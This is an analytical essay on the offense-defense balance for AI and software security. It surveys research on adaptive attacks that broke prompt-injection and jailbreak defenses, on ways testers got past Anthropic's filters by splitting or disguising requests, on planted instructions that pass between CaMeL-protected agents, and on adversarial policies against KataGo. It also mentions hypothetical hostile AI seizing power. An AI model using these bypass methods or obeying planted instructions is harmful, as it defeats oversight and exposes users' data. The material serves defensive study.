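Programmers add new flaws whenever they write new code, so a defender may never finish. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat flaws like customers waiting in a line. New flaws join the line, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it, whichever happens sooner:

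N(t+1) = max{0, N(t) + V(t) − N_d(t) − N_l(t)}

Here N(t) is the number of open flaws at time t, V(t) is the number of new flaws, and N_d(t) and N_l(t) are the numbers patched and exploited. In the simple examples, the defender's patching capacity is constant, while attackers exploit flaws faster when more are open. With 100 new flaws per unit of time and enough capacity to patch 100, attackers still exploited 6.79. Doubling the capacity cut that to 0.29. Because arrivals and patches fluctuate, a defender with no spare capacity repeatedly falls behind for a while, and attackers exploit the backlog.

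Yun and colleagues then ask what happens if AI speeds everything up. They start with five new flaws per unit of time, a defender who can make 2.5 patches, and attackers who exploit 2.06 flaws. When flaws arrive four times as fast and both sides speed up to match, exploits rise to 8.24. Attackers still exploit about 41 percent of flaws, but a year's worth of break-ins now happens in three months. If everything speeds up except the defender, exploits rise to 13.23, or about 66 percent of new flaws.

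These figures are more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size. Over a long period, the number of flaws that arrive must equal the number patched or exploited. With 20 arrivals and at most 2.5 patches, there should be at least 17.5 exploits, not 13.23, and the starting case should have at least 2.5 exploits. The order of the three cases would stay the same.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort works through a fixed stock of flaws and eventually exhausts it. In the model described here, new flaws also arrive faster, so the defender never gets ahead. Whether AI pushes software toward saturation therefore depends partly on whether it helps programmers find flaws faster than it helps them write new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe state a similar condition, that the long run favors defense if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than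 new ones arrive.

Patches also arrive late. Yun and colleagues analyzed more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects, recorded between December 2016 and May 2024. The times from report to patch were heavy-tailed, meaning very long delays were much more common than they would be if each flaw had a constant daily chance of repair. Even a small share of unpatched flaws can undo the benefit of a thorough search. In the 100-flaw example at x = 8, if each flaw the defender has found has an independent 1 percent chance of still being unpatched on the target machine, the attacker's chance rises from 3 percent to about 65 percent.

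A defender can do better by adjusting its patching rate as the backlog grows and shrinks. Yun and colleagues trained a program to choose the rate, and in simulations it reduced successful exploits by up to 55 percent compared with a constant rate. When they replayed the arrivals from the open-source records, the program reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90 percent compared with the projects' actual practice, on the same overall budget. The program only chooses the patching rate, so the gain comes entirely from adapting it. However, the records contain no exploits, and the simulation treats all flaws as equally important. Real maintainers may also be unable to produce a difficult patch sooner just because the backlog is long.

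### Has the balance ever changed much?

The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technology rarely changes the offense-defense balance. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The share of the world's population killed in war shows no clear long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite the move from swords to airstrikes. He suggests that attackers usually have to defend themselves too, so an invention that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, does not necessarily change who is powerful. On this view, people who expect AI to upset the balance have to explain why it would differ from earlier inventions.

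The model offers another possible explanation for the stability in software. If programmers write new code about as fast as both sides improve their searches, search effort per flaw stays roughly constant, and so does the share of flaws that only attackers know about. This would end if AI increased search effort much faster than it increased the amount of flawed code.

The war deaths are weaker evidence. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that death rates don't measure the balance. Theorists usually define the balance for a pair of states and a piece of territory. A strong defense can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that machine guns and barbed wire had moved the balance far toward defense in that war, and that most analysts had failed to notice. The long-run death rate could stay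 flat despite large shifts like this in both directions.

The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. Conquerors later had to defend themselves, but this did not restore the societies they had conquered. An AI system might also not need protection from its own weapons. For example, if it no longer depended on human labor, it could poison the atmosphere at little risk to itself, while people would need sealed shelters to survive.

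Its fourth argument, that the worst wars have become deadlier, is less convincing. One reader answered that wars used to be local and now involve much of the planet, which raises the global death rate even if each country suffers no more. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world figure. Tabarrok's record is a fair reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse in contests between people who share the same needs and can copy each other's weapons. It provides little evidence about contests in which the opponents have different needs and cannot copy each other's weapons.

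### Copying the attacker's strategy

If defenders can copy whatever works for the attacker, many of the attacker's advantages should be short-lived. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a precise version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with hostile or alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and positions useful for many different ends. The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could adopt the same strategy.

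*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, illustrates the idea with an AI system that has acquired a tenth of the world's power. The rest of humanity could divide into nine groups, each as powerful as the AI, and have each group copy its strategy. Each group should do as well as the AI on average, so humanity would keep its 90 percent. Without copying, a group that grows more slowly can lose most of its share. If two investment firms start with equal money and one doubles its money each year while the other triples it, the faster firm has about 98 percent of their combined money after ten years.

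People can't copy a strategy they can't conceive of or carry out. A fund may know that its rival profits from a machine-learning model but lack the engineers to build one, although a copy of the rival's code and data would solve that problem. Some strategies are also useless to people who understand them. For example, people can't defend themselves against a poisoned atmosphere by poisoning it again. Copying works unusually well for software, because a defender can run the attacker's search on its own code and patch what it finds, provided it knows what kind of search to run.

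In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI system which defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes. Christiano replied that users could give the system a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence for later use, and let it choose the method. Wei Dai answered that this was much broader than the narrow tasks Christiano had described when arguing that such systems would be safe.

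The dispute matters even more for bounded services. An instruction to acquire influence has no stopping point, so a system that follows it is not a bounded service. Defenders who rely on bounded services would have to break a rival's strategy into limited tasks, assign each task and combine the results themselves. This takes time, and it works only for the parts of the strategy that someone has recognized.

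## Machine-learning defenses against attackers who adapt

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a program has a limited number of flaws, and a thorough defender eventually finds them all. Nobody can list all the flaws in a trained AI model, because its behavior comes from millions or billions of learned numbers and an attacker can choose among more inputs than anyone could test. Researchers have attacked and defended these models in public for more than a decade, leaving a record of narrow defenses facing adaptive attackers.

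An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, such as a photograph with slightly changed pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its maker trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model will read, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

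### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The first long contest was over adversarial examples. Attackers used the gradient to calculate which small change to each pixel would push the classifier furthest toward a mistake. Some developers built detectors for altered images, and others changed the classifier so that the standard attacks stopped working. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detection methods in 2017. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several other defenses had only obscured the gradient, which attackers could estimate another way. Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of defenses in 2020.

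*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and notes that variants of simple, known attacks were usually enough to break a defense. It names one approach that gave meaningful protection, which was to search for the most damaging alterations during training and train the classifier on them. This helped against the kinds of alteration developers had searched for. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) cites Carlini's judgment that a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought "limited progress".

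### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions argued in October 2025 that developers of language-model defenses had forgotten this lesson. Most developers tested their defenses on a fixed collection of old attack prompts, or ran a generic automated attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues instead tailored an attack to each of 12 published defenses, which were of four types.

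| Type | How it works | Defenses | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text that reminds the model of its real task or tells it to refuse harmful requests | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
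| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy at the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round.

Four kinds of attacker ran this loop. The first uses gradients to calculate which changes of wording would help. This works less reliably for text than for images, and the study used it only against RPO. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its attempts come closer to working. Researchers have trained opponents to beat Go programs in much the same way. The third keeps a pool of attempts and asks a language model to vary the better ones, with up to 800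 queries per scenario. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Between them, they beat every challenge.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people competed with a single run of the search. But the best individual among those who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75 percent.

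The most quoted result concerns Spotlighting, which marks off outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive search for attacks succeeded over 95 percent of the time.

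The size of that jump depends on the model behind the defense. The rise from 1 percent to 99 percent was for Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injection. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks already succeeded more than 20 percent of the time against either defense. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded, while the search succeeded 47 percent of the time against Spotlighting, 69 percent against Prompt Sandwiching, and 75 percent with no added defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this.

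### Why a fixed test set says so little

Suppose a filter is tested on 100 previously collected attacks. Ninety-nine are in a style the filter always recognizes, and one is in a style it never recognizes, so the attack success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who tries one attack of each style will see which gets through and use only that style afterward, succeeding every time. The success rate rises even though the filter is unchanged, because the 1 percent only measured how rare the second style was in the test set.

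A low success rate per attempt also protects little when the attacker can fail repeatedly without penalty. In the competition, about 0.2 percent of submissions got past Prompt Sandwiching on one setting of GPT-5 Mini, but the participants still beat it.

A more useful measure is how many queries a defense adds to a successful attack. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, it took a median of 13 queries. Spotlighting raised this to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped some attacks entirely, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by about half, from 74 to 39 percent.

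### Do these results apply to defenders in general?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defense and deliberately did not study what resources that would take. Their attackers had ample computation and hundreds of tries without penalty. Against filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. No defender noticed the failed attempts, blocked an account or retrained anything.

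These conditions are fair for a filter that an attacker can download and practice on in private, but less realistic for a hosted service whose operator can see the attempts. All 12 defenses stayed fixed during the tests, so their defeat is strong evidence against relying on a learned defense that is never updated, but much weaker evidence about one that its operators keep updating.

The results also do not show that the defenses failed because they were narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model, but its broad knowledge did not enable it to tell planted instructions from real ones, and without an added defense it lost to the search in every scenario.

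In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine defensive setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter written in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter probably worked because the developers knew exactly which secrets it had to block. They could not write such an exact rule for "dangerous advice", so the result supports bounded defenses mainly where it is easy to specify what they must block.

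### Limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this idea to agents that use tools. It uses two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. A quarantined model processes outside material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block actions that break a security policy.

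Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The privileged model writes the steps without seeing the notes. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to send the payroll file to a stranger, the quarantined model may be deceived and write a bad summary, but the program has no step that opens the payroll file. As with Coral's hashed passwords, the designer has removed an assumption, here that the model will recognize a malicious instruction.

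Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. These assessments may differ because they consider different tasks. For example, an agent that has to do whatever an incoming email asks cannot plan its steps before reading the email.

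CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the messaging agent as a trusted command. Although each agent followed its own rules, the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

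The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every system of this kind has such a gap if it has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data. It proposes passing outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with the separate channel.

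Those attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so the score of zero has the same weakness as the scores that Nasr and colleagues criticized. GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against interpreting that result as immunity. The argument that planted text cannot reach a planner is better evidence than the score.

On a benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. If the trend continues, this kind of security will lower success rates less as models improve.

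Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for everything the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with many branches in advance, and the system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step to the program, but a fake cookie notice could trigger the branch written for a real one and send the agent to a malicious website. The design limits which actions the agent can take but does not ensure that the agent's information is true.

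*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a learned defense, which has no proof, with a proved limit on what a model may do. The limit held in all 12 adaptive attempts to get an unauthorized action past it. Twelve attempts would be weak evidence without the proof. The learned defense stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but it may stop fewer when attackers adapt to it.

### Proofs that hold within a distance

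For classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no small change to an input will alter the answer. This is called certified robustness. Suppose a classifier computes a score f(x) for an image x and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that its designers can prove that changing the image by a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d. The answer then cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

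r = |f(x)| / K

With a score of 0.6 and a K of 1, the image is safe against every alteration smaller than 0.6, no matter how skilled the attacker is or how many tries they get. Attack loops like those that broke the 12 defenses would fail within this radius.

The certified radius, however, is small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier method certified 69.8 percent of a standard set of small photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2 percent at a radius of 3. The methods are improving. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built certified classifiers with one to two billion parameters and raised the certified share on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, by up to 8 percent at a radius of 1.

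*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a detector of network break-ins. In every comparison, the detector did better against a fixed set of attacks than its certified minimum. But the proof covers only inputs within a short distance of traffic that the detector has already classified correctly, and an intruder does not have to stay that close. It does not cover someone who rewrites a whole prompt or switches from malicious files to phone calls. Proofs about operating systems also depend on what researchers chose to include.

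### Safeguards that change after a break

Other developers accept that attackers will break a safeguard, so they try to repair it quickly. Peng and colleagues tested how much a defender could learn from a single example of each of six jailbreak methods. They had a language model write many variations on each example, then retrained an input filter on them. This cut the success rate of the same six methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The retrained filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before.

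This is nearly the reverse of the October 2025 study, because the defender adapted while the attackers used variations the researchers had chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, so the defender would have an example to learn from.

Anthropic has rebuilt its Constitutional Classifiers, deployed filters that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, over several generations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways testers got past an earlier version, which filtered the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Some testers scattered a harmful request through harmless text so that the first filter missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the second filter never saw.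 The weakness was again between separate components, and Anthropic fixed it with a single filter that reads the question and answer together.

Red-teamers then attacked each new design. An attack counted as a high-risk break if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
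|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, costly one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Version built for regular use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail. In a month-long trial on real traffic, that version flagged only 0.05 percent of requests. The safeguard became cheaper to run while successful attacks became rarer, the opposite of what we would expect if the attacker's argument were right.

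The number of breaks is small, though. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaks, with about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The three later designs together had 8 breaks, compared with about 19 expected at that rate, so there is better evidence that they improved on the first design than there is for how they rank against each other. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third design. These experts were closer to the well-equipped attackers in the October 2025 study.

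Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises of the kind that defeated the first design on a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32 percent with one disguise, and 49 percent with the other. This difference between the disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

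Each design stayed fixed while red-teamers attacked it, and developers made repairs in the next one. The results therefore show that defenders can learn from breaks, but not how quickly they would do so during a live attack. A user who discovers a jailbreak may also keep it secret, leaving developers no example to train on. Peng and colleagues say that the value of a rapid response depends on how the misuse happens. Retraining helps if an attacker needs weeks of answers to do serious harm, but it comes too late if the first complete answer is enough.

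## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

If a specialist AI can be secure against hostile opponents anywhere, it should be in Go. The rules are short and fixed, both players see the whole board, and the best programs play far better than any human. The task is also precisely defined, whereas a filter for dangerous advice may fail because nobody can define exactly what it has to block. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, so it can't corrupt an update, trick a help desk, or exploit a gap between services.

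In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64.

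### An opponent with a single purpose

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo frozen and gave the attacker access that anyone with a copy could have. It could run any board position through KataGo's network and see the output, but not the network's weights. The attacker learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when looking ahead.

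An attacker that starts with random moves loses every game to a superhuman opponent and learns little. Wang and colleagues therefore began training theirs against an old, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

The first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo's network rated the game as won, and KataGo passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules KataGo had trained with, its area did not count because the attacker's stones were still in it. The attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

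Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw with a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack, which worked even when KataGo searched deeply.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
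| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helps. It helps far too slowly to be a practical defense, since 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo, with a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. They gave it a billion visits for each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

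### A ring of stones

The new attack begins with a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker gradually encloses the ring from outside and then captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

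The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a beginner can beat the attacker, so no single ranking of strength predicts who will beat whom.

With no further training, the attacker also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and did much better with the same strategy, winning 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against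 several programs.

An attacker could therefore have developed the method on a public program and used it against a private one, so keeping a defender's code private would not have been enough. Keeping Leela Zero in reserve in case KataGo failed would not have helped much either, because the same weakness could defeat both programs (a common-cause failure).

### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 percent of its practice games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of another 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of games against the same version at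 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more determined defenses would work. They attacked later versions of KataGo, whose training included a growing collection of ring positions. They also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

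| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
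| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows Pelrine winning this way against KataGo running with almost no search, but notes that the method requires more precision as the search gets deeper and is hard for people to learn.

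None of the defenses stopped every new attack, but they made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost most games to the separate attacker at 512 visits and very few at 4,096. The rounds of attack and defense took about 6,600 GPU-days, on top of the 21,700 already used for the original network, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. The hardened program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the version it started from.

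The vision transformer reached roughly the level of the best humans when it searched deeply, and it won two of three games against professionals. It took only 563 GPU-days to train, much less than its attacker, so its defeat is weak evidence about how much compute an attack needs. But the defeat shows that the weakness is not specific to the usual kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

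### Why cheap repairs did not win

Most of the defender's computing went into playing Go well, not into resisting attacks, so the last column of the table understates how much computing an attack takes relative to a defense. For a single repair, the defender probably used far less computing than the attacker. KataGo used about 2,800 GPU-days of training between December 2022 and May 2023. If practice from ring positions took 0.08 percent of that, it used about 2 GPU-days, and even at a few tenths of a percent it would have used only about 10. The attacker needed 1,155 GPU-days to start winning again. This rough estimate leaves out the work of people who collected the positions, and the defender also needed someone to reveal the attack first. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that defending against a known attack takes few resources compared with finding one.

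KataGo kept losing because each repair worked mainly against the attacks used in its training. A human who understands one ring of stones can deal with a longer one, or one with different stones inside. KataGo's network did not generalize like this, even after thousands of games in which rings mattered. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender can eventually find every flaw, but fixing one version of the attack on KataGo left an unknown number of others open.

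In the nine-round arms race, the side that had trained last usually won. Every attacker in these two studies trained against a frozen opponent, and those that beat the repaired versions of KataGo trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defense that updates itself while an attacker trains against it, but they did not build one. If repairs really do take hundreds of times less compute than attacks, a program repaired every few days might be much harder to beat.

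The ring attack was still a standard example of such failures in late 2025. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares it with MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a game-playing program fails, without training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues had said that the main obstacle to a better defense was how slowly attacks could be found, so faster methods could give defenders many more examples to train on, though attackers could use those methods too.

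### Being better at a task and being hard to beat

KataGo is strong evidence that a specialist does its task better than a generalist, at least when the generalists are people, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a specialist can resist an opponent designed to defeat it. Its training prepared it for opponents that play roughly as it does, which is a much narrower range than the rules of Go allow. People who favor specialized defenders sometimes move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

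The attacker was even narrower than KataGo, since it could do nothing well except beat KataGo and a few similar programs, so the result does not show that general systems defeat narrow ones. An unbounded agent could use this method without being good at Go. It would need a copy of the defender, or of something similar, and enough computing power to train its own specialist.

A little outside help could make a large difference. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test badly, because an amateur can defeat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring. But somebody has to know when to take over, and the program's win estimate gives no warning if it still shows 99 percent. A separate checker would have to detect the danger directly,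 and it would help most if it were trained differently from the program.

### Specialists and general models in cyber defense

In computer security, specialists may not even have the skill advantage that KataGo has in Go. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, is unusually good at finding software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model gained this skill from training in coding, reasoning and acting independently, without being trained on security tasks.

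Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier leading models. When testers directed it to attack and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. This is good evidence that broad training can produce strong hacking skills, but weaker evidence about defense. The institute also compared Mythos Preview with other leading models rather than with security specialists.

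The most direct comparison of general and specialist models seems at first to favor specialists. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated company and military networks. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from Anthropic. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller security model that an organization can run on its own computers. According to the paper's summary, alias2-mini matched the larger model's defensive results in several scenarios and detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex one.

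| Test | Opus 4.6 as defender | alias2-mini as defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, a set of simulated networks | Blocked every capture in two scenarios with the best strategy | Matched Opus 4.6 under both strategies tested |
| Military intelligence network | Attacker took no machines, against 16 with no defender | Matched Opus 4.6 |
| Company network | Attacker took 45% fewer machines and advanced a third as fast | Detected the attacker 10 times faster, but lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender |

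The faster detection therefore came in the one scenario where alias2-mini failed. It noticed the intruder and removed malicious software, which Opus 4.6 had not done, but it did not change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. Detection was of little use without a sound response. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit protections already in place for alias2-mini's success on the military network, so that result may owe more to the network than to the model.

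*Synthetic APTs* (2026), by the same group, supports this interpretation. With alias2-mini defending, an Opus 4.6 attacker won all five listed runs in one scenario and none of the five in the other. A different defending model did not change the outcome.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes mostly from researchers at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. The others work for the firm that supplied the military and company networks. The paper reports the model's failure openly. A later paper, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), argues that European security rules should make room for continuous defense by AI agents. It repeats that alias2-mini matched a leading model and detected the attacker ten times faster, but leaves out that the attacker then took almost the whole network.

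The comparison also mixes specialization with size, because alias2-mini has only about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A fairer test would compare it with a general model of similar size. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured nothing on MHBench and only 1 of 27 targets in another test. *ClawSentry* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, argues that skill at attack and skill at defense are one capability. If a model can defend some networks well and still be nearly useless for breaking into them, the two skills are at least partly separable, and such a model would be safer to distribute widely.

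A specialist can be a general model given a narrow job rather than a separately trained model. *ClawSentry* cites a Microsoft report of a system that coordinates more than a hundred specialized agents running on several models. The system scored 88.4 percent on CyberGym, a test in which AI systems reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. The best single model scored 83.1 percent, so the system failed on about a third fewer flaws. Microsoft was reporting on its own product, and reproducing flaws is only one part of defense. But the result fits Drexler's picture of many limited services working together, and it suggests that a model with broad knowledge can be useful in a narrow job. *ClawSentry*'s own monitor similarly uses an inexpensive general model to review another agent's actions.

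None of these security tests pitted a defender against an opponent trained to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. The Opus 4.6 attacker had not been trained against alias2-mini, and the flaws in CyberGym do not change in response to the system searching for them. The tests measure how skilled a defender is against a capable opponent it is facing for the first time. It is still unknown how long the same defender would last against an attacker that had practiced on a copy of it for months.

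## DARPA's contests for automated cyber defense

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has held two large public contests for machines that defend software. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines attacked one another while repairing their own programs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, machines competed to find and fix flaws in real code but did not attack one another.

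### Seven machines in Las Vegas

Hackers have long played a game called capture the flag. In one version, every team gets the same flawed programs and defends its own copies while attacking everyone else's. On August 4, 2016, DARPA held the first such tournament played entirely by computers, whose builders could only watch. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists seven systems and 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or less than six minutes per round.

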